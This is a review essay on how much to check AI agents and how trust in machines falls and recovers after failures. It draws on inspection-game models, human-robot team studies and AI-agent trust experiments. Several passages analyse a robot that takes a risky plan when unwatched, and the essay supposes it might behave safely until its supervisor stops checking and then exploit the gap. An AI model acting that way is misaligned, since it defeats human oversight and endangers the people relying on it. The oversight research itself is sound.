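*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another: a stronger check is worthwhile only if the loss prevented by catching more errors exceeds the extra resources spent on checking. Suppose the developer could spend five minutes on a check that catches 95% of failures instead of one minute on a check that catches 80%. With a 90% reliable agent, the four extra minutes would prevent an average loss of only 45 seconds. According to the paper, checking the input to a step also doesn't catch errors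 the step itself introduces, so even a perfect input check has limited value if most errors arise that way.

### A robot that may not be watched

A machine that chooses between plans according to their cost may behave differently if its planning accounts for the chance that someone is watching, whereas watching a faulty pump doesn't make it fail less often. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) models this as a game between a robot and its human supervisor.

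In their example, a robot has to bring an employee coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. The safe plan is two trips, and the risky plan is to carry both on one tray, which saves a trip down a long corridor but might spill coffee on the parcel. Some supervisors would object to the risky plan and others wouldn't, and the robot doesn't know which kind it has. It has a reason to choose the risky plan because it may have other jobs to do or other supervisors to serve.

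The supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot starts, watch the robot carry it out, or not look. With a supervisor who objects to the risky plan, the costs to each side are:

| | Supervisor inspects the plan | Supervisor watches the work | Supervisor doesn't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky plan** | Robot 23.54, supervisor 1.835 | Robot 26.54, supervisor 9.5 | Robot 13.54, supervisor 20 |
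| **Safe plan** | Robot 17.80, supervisor 0.95 | Robot 17.80, supervisor 8 | Robot 17.80, supervisor 0 |

The robot incurs penalties for planning and carrying out the job, plus 20 if the supervisor stops it. The supervisor's penalties include the effort of looking, the inconvenience of stopping an unsafe plan, and 20 for letting one go ahead unnoticed.

When the supervisor minds the risky plan, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the supervisor never looks, the robot does best with the risky plan. The supervisor should then inspect, which makes the safe plan better for the robot. But if the robot always chooses the safe plan, inspecting it wastes effort, so the supervisor does best to stop. If the supervisor doesn't mind the risky plan, the choices are stable because the robot takes that plan and the supervisor has no need to look.

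In the standard solution to such a game, both sides choose at random with set odds. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's odds depend only on the other side's payoffs. Here the supervisor would inspect about 43% of plans, and the robot would choose the risky plan about 5% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues reject this solution because a robot that sometimes chooses the risky plan can't guarantee safety.

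### The trust boundary

Instead, they look for observation rates that make the safe plan cheaper for the robot on average. They call the edge of this region the trust boundary. Let *N* be the share of occasions on which the supervisor doesn't look and *E* the share on which the supervisor watches the work, with plan inspections making up the rest. In the delivery example, the robot keeps to the safe plan as long as

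*10N − 3E < 5.74*

To keep the robot on the safe plan, a supervisor who only inspects plans must do so at least 43% of the time. One who only watches the work needs to do so about 33% of the time, because the robot loses more if someone stops it halfway. But watching takes much more effort than reading a plan, so inspecting plans still takes less effort overall.

This works only if the robot predicts that the supervisor will keep inspecting. Once the robot always chooses the safe plan, each inspection seems pointless, but if the supervisor stops inspecting, the problem returns. *Inspection games*, a survey of this branch of game theory, describes the remedy as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

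In a simplified example, a robot's penalty is 10 for the safe plan and 6 for the risky plan, plus 20 if a supervisor stops it. Half of all supervisors would stop the risky plan if they were watching. If the supervisor watches a share *w* of the time, the risky plan's average penalty is 6 + (*w* × ½ × 20), or 6 + 10*w*. This reaches 10 when *w* is 0.4, so watching just over 40% of the time is enough to make the safe plan better for the robot.

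Sengupta and colleagues' own formula gives a different answer for the same numbers, because it counts two things differently. The simplified case assumes that the robot has already paid the full cost of the risky plan when the supervisor stops it. In their formula, a robot stopped before it starts saves the cost of carrying out the plan. They also calculate the boundary only for a supervisor who objects, while the simplified case averages over both kinds. If the whole cost of 6 comes from carrying out the plan, the required rates are:

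| | Average over both kinds of supervisor | Supervisor who certainly objects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has paid the full cost when stopped | 40% | 20% |
| Robot is stopped before it starts | 57% | 29% |

The choice of supervisor also matters for the delivery robot. A robot that assigns a 50% chance to its supervisor accepting the risky plan expects to lose less from an inspection. The supervisor would then have to inspect 85% of plans, rather than 43%, for the robot to choose the safe one. Sengupta and colleagues' boundary is therefore too low for the situation they describe, in which the robot is uncertain which kind of supervisor it has.

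### Heavier penalties and fewer checks

Heavier penalties can reduce the amount of watching required, but this trade-off has practical limits. In the simplified case, doubling the penalty to 40 would halve the required watching to 20%. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar effect when someone pays for delegated work. In theory, the payer can keep cutting costs by inspecting less often and paying more for the work they do inspect, but in practice the payments would become too large for any real budget and too unlikely to attract anyone who dislikes risk.

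Heavier penalties may also lead inspectors to inspect less. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, explains that game theory predicts higher punishment will lead to less inspection and no less crime if both sides reason perfectly and the inspector has not committed to an inspection rate. But people seem not to think that far ahead. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, conclude from two laboratory experiments that punishment does deter crime.

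The same problem can arise when one AI model checks another. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to examine the answers. They too find no stable pair of fixed choices, and that stronger penalties can deter the solver but weaken the auditor's incentive to look. To address this, they keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. With a small coding model, this reduced hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) by up to 52% compared with their best alternative.

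None of this helps with a machine that fails by accident. If the developer's agent deleted the folder because it misunderstood her instructions, expecting an inspection would not have stopped it, and the break-even rule is the better guide to when to check.

### How people divided their time

Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine splitting an hour between monitoring a robot and grading exam papers for pay. The students saw what each combination of choices would earn them, and knew that the robot might choose a riskier plan if they watched too little. Each student made five attempts and saw the result each time. The best strategy was to monitor for just under 20 minutes.

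On the first attempt, five students came close to the best strategy. Another 18 monitored for longer than they needed to, and nine spent so much time grading that the robot took the risky plan and failed. By the last two attempts, most choices were close to the best one. But 15 students who were earning well kept changing their strategy, and sometimes lost a lot by cutting their monitoring too far. When asked, 24 of the 31 students who answered said they would follow software that calculated the best strategy.

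These results suggest that people can learn roughly how much to monitor when they know the payoffs and soon see the result. They provide little evidence about whether people can sustain that monitoring, because the students only allocated imaginary minutes and most finished the whole study within five minutes. Supervisors at work also rarely have a table of payoffs, and may wait months for a failure.

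In each of ten rounds of Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment, participants could watch a robot or label images for an extra 100 points, but they lost 200 points if the robot failed while they weren't watching. The researchers recruited 79 people but excluded anyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, because they wanted to study reactions to what the robot did. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it removes the people who checked least, so the experiment can't show how often people choose to check.

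### Fatigue, interruptions and learning

In both the break-even rule and the monitoring game, every check is equally effective. But the testers in Anthropic's study became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. If the developer's chance of catching a failure fell from 80% to 40% over an afternoon, her break-even reliability would drop from 96.3% to 92.7%. Checking a trivial job may also tire her and make her miss something in an important one, an effect that neither model includes.

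*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that people can't review more work just because their agents can produce more. Someone who can manage only 20 careful checks a day should use them on the jobs where a check prevents the largest expected loss, even if the rule calls for 200. In one extension of their model, Huang and colleagues limit time and attention, and find that this can lead people to check less or delegate more.

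Switching attention also takes time. A one-minute check may take four minutes if the developer needs another three to find her place in the document again. She could save time by checking several jobs together, but this would weaken the deterrent in the monitoring game. If the robot could predict which 20 minutes of the hour its supervisor would be watching, it could take the risky plan in the other 40. Unpredictable checks are the best deterrent, but they also interrupt the supervisor most.

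The break-even rule also leaves out the information a check gives about the agent's reliability. If the developer never checks an agent's work because she believes it is 99% reliable, she may not find out when an update makes it worse. An occasional check can be worthwhile above the threshold for this reason alone.

Sengupta and colleagues model a single round, so their game leaves out what the robot and its supervisor might learn from earlier rounds. They suggest that in a longer relationship, a robot might choose safe plans until its supervisor stopped checking, then take the risky plan when the stakes were high. A supervisor who checked less after every run of good behaviour would be especially vulnerable to this.

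## What close checking and intervention cost a team

The break-even rule treats the cost of a check as known, but in practice someone has to measure it and separate the losses caused by distrust from those the failure would have caused anyway. The ten minutes the developer spent restoring the folder were due to the failure itself, so only the hours spent watching the agent and redoing its work could be due to lost trust.

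### Search-and-rescue missions with and without an operator

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) had real robots do the same job with and without an operator's interventions, to find out how the interventions helped or hurt. They modelled their missions on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. A find counted only if the team identified the object correctly and placed it within five metres of its true position.

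Four of the 16 missions were hour-long runs in Australian caves, and the researchers analysed the logs from these runs. Operators drove the robots by remote control for only 3.6% of the time, mainly to send them to new areas, and this led to two extra finds.

The other 12 missions were a controlled comparison on an outdoor course in Brisbane. Two expert operators, who had each done about 100 runs before, worked with three or four ground robots on three course layouts. On each layout, the operator first had full control for 30 minutes, then watched the robots search the same course without his help. In both conditions, he reviewed the robots' detections and submitted the finds. Each course contained 16 objects.

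| Course and operator | Found with the operator in control | Found by the robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the robots' total as 81, which seems to include two finds that the operator submitted after time had run out.

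With an operator in control, the team found more objects in half the pairs of missions and the same number in the other half. But seven of the 11 extra objects were found in one pair, in which an added obstacle left a gap that the robots could not get past by themselves.

Being able to intervene did take up some of the operators' attention. They found the missions more demanding and were slower to deal with what the robots detected. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. When they could not steer the robots, these steps took 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds.

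On the first mission, a robot detected the "survivor" after 43 seconds, but the operator did not report it until almost 14 minutes into the run, a delay that could matter in a real rescue. When the robots searched the same course alone, they took more than four minutes to detect the survivor, but the operator reported it before the eighth minute.

Some of the difference may come from the order of the missions. The operator always steered first, so he had already seen many of the same objects in the same places by the time he watched the robots search alone. Robinson and colleagues also note that the operators were not trying to report finds as fast as possible.

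The operators steered the robots mostly to save time, to send them to promising areas or to get them through difficult terrain, rather than out of distrust. An operator who fully trusted the robots might have done the same.

### Taking over without confidence

The clearest example of a loss from distrust comes from another cave run, outside the controlled comparison. An operator recalled that he and his colleague at times "didn't have confidence in the autonomy" and took manual control. In doing so, he said, "we caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". This is one person's recollection, and nobody knows what the robots would have done without the intervention.

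Leaving a robot alone can also lead to accidents. During one of the Brisbane missions without intervention, a four-legged robot walked into some grass and fell. The operator said afterwards that he would have moved it away, which might have prevented the fall.

People can also intervene too early because they don't know what a machine can recover from. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels, using the same autonomy software as the team's competition robots. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a new destination. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, who waited until closer to when the robot was really stuck. Jiang and colleagues think that people who knew more about the robot gave it more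 time to recover on its own. The novices had little or no experience with such robots, so an early intervention is not necessarily a sign that someone has lost trust.

People who intervene do not always improve on what the machine was about to do. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a robot while it learned three simulated tasks. They tended to intervene at a sensible time, when the robot's progress stalled. But the researchers estimated how much each action would help, and by that measure the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

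### Separating distrust from the failure

A team may slow down after a failure even if nobody's trust has changed. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, a 2024 experiment, people took 8 minutes 28 seconds to complete a mission with interrupted communications, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds when communications worked. They also sent the two robots an average of 35 messages instead of 12. A person whose robot doesn't respond has to try again or wait, however much they trust it, so the extra messages aren't necessarily a sign of anxious checking.

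Other researchers have kept the teammate's ability constant and changed what people believe about it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled a teammate that the researchers presented as an AI. These teams performed worse than teams that knew they were all human, and the gap was wider on difficult tasks. The lower performance therefore seems to have come from people's beliefs about their teammate and how they worked with it. However, these people had not seen the AI fail, so the experiment shows that a prior attitude can reduce performance but does not test the effect of losing trust.

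Correlations between trust and speed are harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues studied 30 teams, each with two people and two software agents that moved blocks. Teams with higher trust finished sooner, but the researchers had made some agents 100% reliable and others 50%. People would trust a reliable agent more, and it would also deliver more blocks, so the correlation does not show that trust made the teams faster.

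### Helping a machine less after it fails

When the machine also depends on the person, lost trust can hurt the team in a way that checking time doesn't measure. An operator who no longer trusts a robot may be slower to help it, so the robot gets less done even if nobody watches it more closely.

Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, tested this with 54 people in a simple computer game. In the title, "trustworthiness" means how far the robot could count on the person. Each participant worked with a virtual robot to move boxes out of a house. Either could carry a light box alone, but a heavy box needed both. One carrier could move a medium box, but 30 times more slowly. When the robot needed help, a red exclamation mark appeared beside it.

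Everyone played twice. For half the participants, the robot worked properly both times. For the other half, in the second game it broke eight boxes, put four in the wrong place and went for three out of order.

| Average | Robot worked in both games | Robot failed in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.15, then 4.02 | 4.15, then 1.44 |
| Seconds to answer a call for help | 12.1, then 7.5 | 15.0, then 30.4 |
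| Times the person asked the robot for help | 6.2, then 6.5 | 7.0, then 4.9 |
| Boxes carried together for each one carried alone | 1.11, then 1.02 | 1.18, then 0.83 |

People who worked with the reliable robot got quicker at helping it, while those whose robot failed took twice as long as before. The group whose robot failed also asked for its help less often and carried more boxes alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. Even the response time result is fairly weak, because it was the only one of four behavioural measures to reach significance, and response times varied so widely that a few people who largely ignored the robot could account for much of the change in the average.

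Participants' explanations fit the idea that distrust made them less helpful. Of the 27 people whose robot failed, 22 said they changed strategy because of its performance and their trust in it. But carrying a box with a robot that may break it is a poor use of time, so a player who wanted the highest score might have helped less without feeling any differently about the robot. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suspect that lower trust caused the slower help, but say this needs further study.

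If the effect is real, it could make a machine look worse than it is. A robot that waits 30 seconds for help with each heavy box delivers fewer boxes, and its partner may blame the robot for the delay.

### Workers who avoid an AI teammate

People at work can withdraw from a machine in more ways than players in a game can. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. The teams had added an AI agent to their group chats and shared documents, where it could answer questions, file bug reports, schedule meetings and send people messages without being asked.

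Some of the costs came from distrust. One worker said they had to watch the agent's "every action at the moment". Another learned early on not to trust it and began to ignore it. Some teams moved conversations about hiring to places where the agent could not read them, because they did not trust it to keep the information private.

The agent's mistakes also took up time directly. It once mistook different versions of a document for contradictions and left a string of comments about errors that did not exist. Several developers spent part of their morning reading them. They would have lost that time whatever they thought of the agent, and perhaps more if they had trusted the comments.

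Other people withdrew because they felt the agent was watching them. It sometimes sent them private messages about the tone of what they had written, and once flagged a sarcastic joke. One person felt a need to be "super positive all the time". Another moved to a private chat to preserve some autonomy, and a third suspected that their team was using its shared chat less. Making the agent more accurate might not bring these people back, because they objected to its presence and role as well as its errors.

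When people leave a shared chat, they lose the agent's help. Colleagues who stay may also miss information, and the agent's answers may get worse because it has less to work with. Qadri and colleagues did not measure either effect, but some interviewees complained that the agent was less useful when it could not draw on private conversations.

One interviewee described a problem caused by too little checking. When the agent responded to a request in the group chat, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and said nothing, even though the agent was not helping and the person who had asked was still waiting. A more suspicious team might have read the agent's reply and stepped in.

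The interviews reveal drawbacks that an experiment with boxes could miss, but they don't show how common those drawbacks are. The researchers deliberately chose people with a mix of positive and negative views, and one participant called the agent a "lifesaver".

### AI agents that pay to check each other

The cost of checking is easier to measure when every check has a price. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put AI models into a survival game that sets one. Four agents are trapped in a room, and each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. To escape, one of them must submit all four answers as a password. The agents can see which teammates have endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. Each starts with four coins and has three options in every round:

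- **Pass.** The agent does nothing.
- **Verify.** The agent pays one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently.
- **Volunteer.** The agent submits a password. If it is right, all the surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, that agent dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the rest score nothing. Checking therefore lowers an agent's score, but so do trusting a wrong answer and waiting too long.

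Three of the agents ran on the model Chen was testing. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. Some models check a lot whoever they are working with, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally during a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. Chen treats a fall in checking below this baseline as trust.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory and a reliable partner | Fall | Coins per agent per game with a reliable partner |
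|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 3.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 0.86 |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when their partner was always right. When the partner was reliable for three games and then failed twice, checking rose again. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game in such a run, nearly twice as many as with a partner that never failed.

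The models also differed in whom they checked. After a failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the partner that had been wrong. The two Claude models spread their checks across the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes. In the milk plant, by contrast, operators who distrusted one component did not lose trust in components that were independent of it.

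Suspicion faded more slowly when failures came close together. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner, compared with 24% when the failures were in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so clustered failures led these two models to shift checks toward the unreliable partner rather than add more.

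### Losing through indecision

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reduced its checking, had the lowest score in each of Chen's six conditions. In the games with an unreliable partner, it checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and volunteered about half as often. 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered, and the other 1% came from submitting a wrong password.

Chen concludes that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost through indecision rather than misplaced trust. That describes how its agents died, but it doesn't show that distrust made them indecisive. Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of the two smaller models and may have been poor at deciding when to act for other reasons. GPT-5.4 mini, which checked little from the start, also formed little trust by Chen's measure, yet it outscored both Claude models when its partner was reliable. In this game, a low level of checking and a willingness to act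 seem to have mattered more than how far a model's checking fell.

Checking less was not always best either. With a reliable partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.1, but its score halved when the partner failed in the first and fifth games.

Delay is also a drawback when people do the checking. A rescue operator who keeps confirming a survivor's position may lose more by waiting than by sending help to a slightly wrong location. The break-even rule can include this if it counts the delay a check causes as well as the effort. Chen's baseline could also be useful in studies of people. A researcher could compare how much someone checks a machine that has failed with how much they check one they know nothing about, which would help separate lost trust from ordinary caution.

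The size of the losses can't be generalized to workplaces, where a pause rarely does as much harm as in a game that kills someone whenever nobody acts. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and Chen ran each model only five times with the reliable partner and ten times with each pattern of failures. Unlike people, the models did not get tired or lose their place in another task. Like studies that infer distrust from eye movements, the experiment can't show whether distrust causes checking.

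### Whether the team had an advantage to lose

The harm from losing trust also depends on how good the team was to begin with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

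The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

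People would have done better on the hotel reviews if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. They must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This is a measured loss from intervention, but distrust may not have caused it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to rely on it.

A team that does worse than its AI can still lose a lot if people stop using the AI. If someone gave up on it after a bad mistake, their accuracy would drop from 69% to 55% on the hotel reviews and from 90% to 81% on the birds. The loss would be larger on the hotel reviews, where the combination had no advantage over the AI alone. The loss depends on what replaces the AI, which is usually a person working without it.

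The average has not improved with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the much smaller set of results that included how the AI performed alone. It also averages over a wide range of tasks, so it is weak evidence about any particular team.

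In the newer studies, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This finding was exploratory, and the tasks that researchers chose to divide may have suited teamwork anyway. In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision, so the task wasn't divided in this way. The Brisbane operators and robots divided the work more, since the robots did most of the searching and the operator could take over when a robot couldn't get through a gap.

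## How far trust falls after a failure, and how it returns

The damage from a loss of trust depends partly on how long the loss lasts. The developer restored the deleted folder in ten minutes, but her response to the deletion took most of the afternoon. If she is still reading the agent's every command a month later, she will have lost days of work to checking, which makes sense only if the agent still needs that much watching.

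Her trust could have fallen further than the deletion justified, or returned too slowly when the agent did well afterwards. To judge either, we need some idea of how trust should change with evidence. Mathematical models can provide this, even though people don't follow them exactly.

### Lee and Moray's equation

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust in the plant from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

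Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which multiply out to:

*trust now = 0.57 × (last trust) − 0.74 × (fault now) + 0.296 × (last fault) + 0.062 × (performance now) − 0.013 × (last performance)*

Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. The fault code is 0 when nothing is wrong and otherwise runs from 1, for a pump about 15% off its setting, to 4, for one about 35% off. The first term carries over a little more than half of the previous trust rating. The previous fault has a plus sign because it cancels part of the drop still carried over in that rating, so trust rebounds once the fault clears.

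Suppose the plant runs steadily at 80% with no faults, which gives a trust of about 9.1. Then, for one trial, the pump is 35% off, performance drops to 60%, and trust falls to 4.9. On the next trial everything is normal again and trust jumps to 8.2, then climbs slowly through 8.6 and 8.8. If the fault persists instead, trust falls to 4.0 on the second trial and eventually levels off at about 2.7.

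The equation therefore describes people who lose a lot of trust after a brief fault and regain most of it quickly. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator also began to regain trust within seconds of the last swerve. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding ratings from before the previous trial did not improve the equation's fit. Older events still have a small effect because they influenced the previous rating.

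The equation has limits as a general account of trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that it needs measures of faults and performance that may exist only for this experiment, and that it doesn't explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum. In the equation, a fault of a given size also lowers trust by the same amount whether it is the first or the fiftieth, and a rise in performance raises trust as much as an equal fall lowers it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) allows good and bad performance to have different effects by switching between several linear equations.

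Raeth and Reising wanted to use the equation in fighter cockpits, and replaced the values from the last trial with averages over a longer period. In a simulated mission with seven failures, trust fell to 19% for a pilot who gave older events a good deal of weight, and to 14% for one who reacted mainly to the latest events. But the first pilot took about 17 minutes longer to return to 90%. Raeth and Reising chose the weights themselves, so these figures are not evidence about real pilots. They do illustrate how giving older events more weight can reduce the loss of trust after each failure but slow its recovery.

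### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a belief that people update by counting. A person starts with some number of imagined successes, *S*, and failures, *F*, which represent what they expect of the machine. Trust is the share of successes:

*trust = S / (S + F)*

Each real success adds a fixed amount to *S*, and each real failure adds a fixed amount to *F*. These amounts can differ, so the model allows for people who take failures more seriously than successes. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a rate, and the formula gives its average.)

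Suppose the developer starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 49 successes and 1 failure, so her trust is 0.98. This is above the threshold in the earlier break-even example, where checking stopped being worthwhile once the agent's reliability passed 26/27, or about 96.3%. She therefore leaves the agent alone, and it then fails once.

| Weight of a failure, if a success counts as 1 | Trust after the failure | Successes needed to rise above the threshold |
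|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 4 |
| 2 | 94.2% | 30 |
| 5 | 89.1% | 108 |

With equal weights, three successes bring her exactly back to 26/27 and the fourth takes her past it. If a failure counts five times as much, the drop in percentage points is less than six times as large, but recovery takes 27 times as long. A moderate overreaction to one failure can therefore cause unnecessary checking for a very long time.

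Giving failures extra weight also lowers the level at which trust eventually settles. If the agent's reliability is *r* and a failure counts *k* times as much as a success, that level is *r* / (*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)), which equals *r* when the weights are equal. With *k* at 5, trust in a 98% reliable agent settles at about 91%. A reliability of 96.3% is enough to justify leaving the agent alone, but the developer's trust would stay above her threshold in the long run only if the agent were more than 99.2% reliable. If its reliability were between those two figures, she would go on checking it indefinitely.

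Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Over 100 trials, the model's predictions of trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. The new model was updated during the trials with each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that. Guo and Yang had also restricted the older models to the detector's record of successes and failures, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

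One reason for the better fit is that an estimate based on a count of successes and failures changes less with each new observation as the count grows. If successes and failures carry equal weight, one failure lowers a person's estimate from 80% to 67% after five observations, but only to 79% after 100. Most participants' trust followed this pattern, varying a lot at first and then steadying.

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang call people whose trust kept swinging "oscillators" and those whose trust stayed low throughout "disbelievers". Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust, however well the detector performed. A run of good performance that restores most users' trust may have no effect on people like these.

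A simple count also ignores the order of events, so two failures in a row have the same final effect as two failures a year apart. But in Chen's survival game, two of the AI models took longer to trust a partner again when its failures came close together. The simple count also assumes that the machine's ability never changes. Suppose the developer has counted 980 successes and 20 failures when an update makes her agent fail half the time. With equal weights, it would take about 38 more jobs, 19 of them failures, before her trust fell below the threshold. Trust would fall much faster under Lee and Moray's equation, which depends mostly on recent events.

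### Do people overreact to each failure?

Failures usually move trust more than successes do. This is not necessarily a bias, because the same thing happens when trust is simply the share of attempts that succeeded. After 49 successes and 1 failure, another failure lowers that share by about 1.9 percentage points, while another success raises it by about 0.04. Someone who already expects a success learns little from seeing one.

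Yang and colleagues measured these changes one at a time. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then saw 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one they had not. For each pair, they picked the picture they remembered, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

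| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as good advice raised it, but this ratio is weak evidence that people overreact to failures. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives four pieces of good advice for every bad one. For trust to hold steady, each failure must cancel the gains from about four successes, however people weigh the two.

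The level at which trust settles is more informative. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% reliable aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. People evidently noticed how reliable their aid was, though their trust ended somewhat below its true reliability. If trust had settled by then, and if a rating of 74 means a belief that the aid is right 74% of the time, Guo and Yang's formula implies that a failure counted between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. Both assumptions are doubtful, the second because people may use a trust scale differently from a probability scale. But the estimate suggests a much milder overreaction than the fivefold weight in the example.

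The changes in trust also depended on factors unrelated to the quality of the advice. Trust fell by 5.0 points among people who had chosen correctly and then followed bad advice to a wrong answer, but by 3.7 among those who ignored equally bad advice and stayed right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning that people partly forgive an error if it does no harm. Another explanation is that people follow advice when they trust the aid most, and so have more trust to lose. A harmless error still lowered trust, as it did among Muir and Moray's operators.

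People gained less trust from good advice when they had already got the right answer without it. Experts may therefore regain trust in a machine more slowly than novices, because they learn less from watching it do what they could have done themselves. If the developer's agent loses 5.0 points of trust after a bad job and regains 1.2 points with each good one, it needs more than four good jobs to recover. At 1.9 points a job, it needs fewer than three.

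### The manual-control trap

All these estimates of recovery assume that the person sees the machine succeed. If the developer shuts the agent down and does the work by hand, her count stops at 49 successes and 2 failures, and her trust stays just below the threshold.

Suppose many developers start with the same belief about how reliable their agents are. Each agent is in fact 98% reliable, and each developer abandons it for good if trust falls below 26/27. If they give a failure the same weight as a success, the first failure makes them quit only if it comes within the first three jobs, which happens to about 6% of them. If they give a failure double weight, they quit if the first one comes within the first 29 jobs, which happens to 44%. With five times the weight, the range grows to 107 jobs, and 88% quit. The developers who quit have given up an agent reliable enough to leave unchecked,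 and because they no longer use it, they won't see any evidence that could change their minds.

Operators seem to find it easier to leave automation than to return to it. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied what people did before severe accidents in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances impaired their ability to run the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic, and the rest stayed in manual even when this led to catastrophic failure. Distrust may explain this, but so may habit or a belief that people should take charge in an emergency.

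Victor Riley, who ran experiments on pilots' use of automation, told Raeth and Reising that if pilots can do a task themselves and use automation only to save effort, they will switch it off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers.

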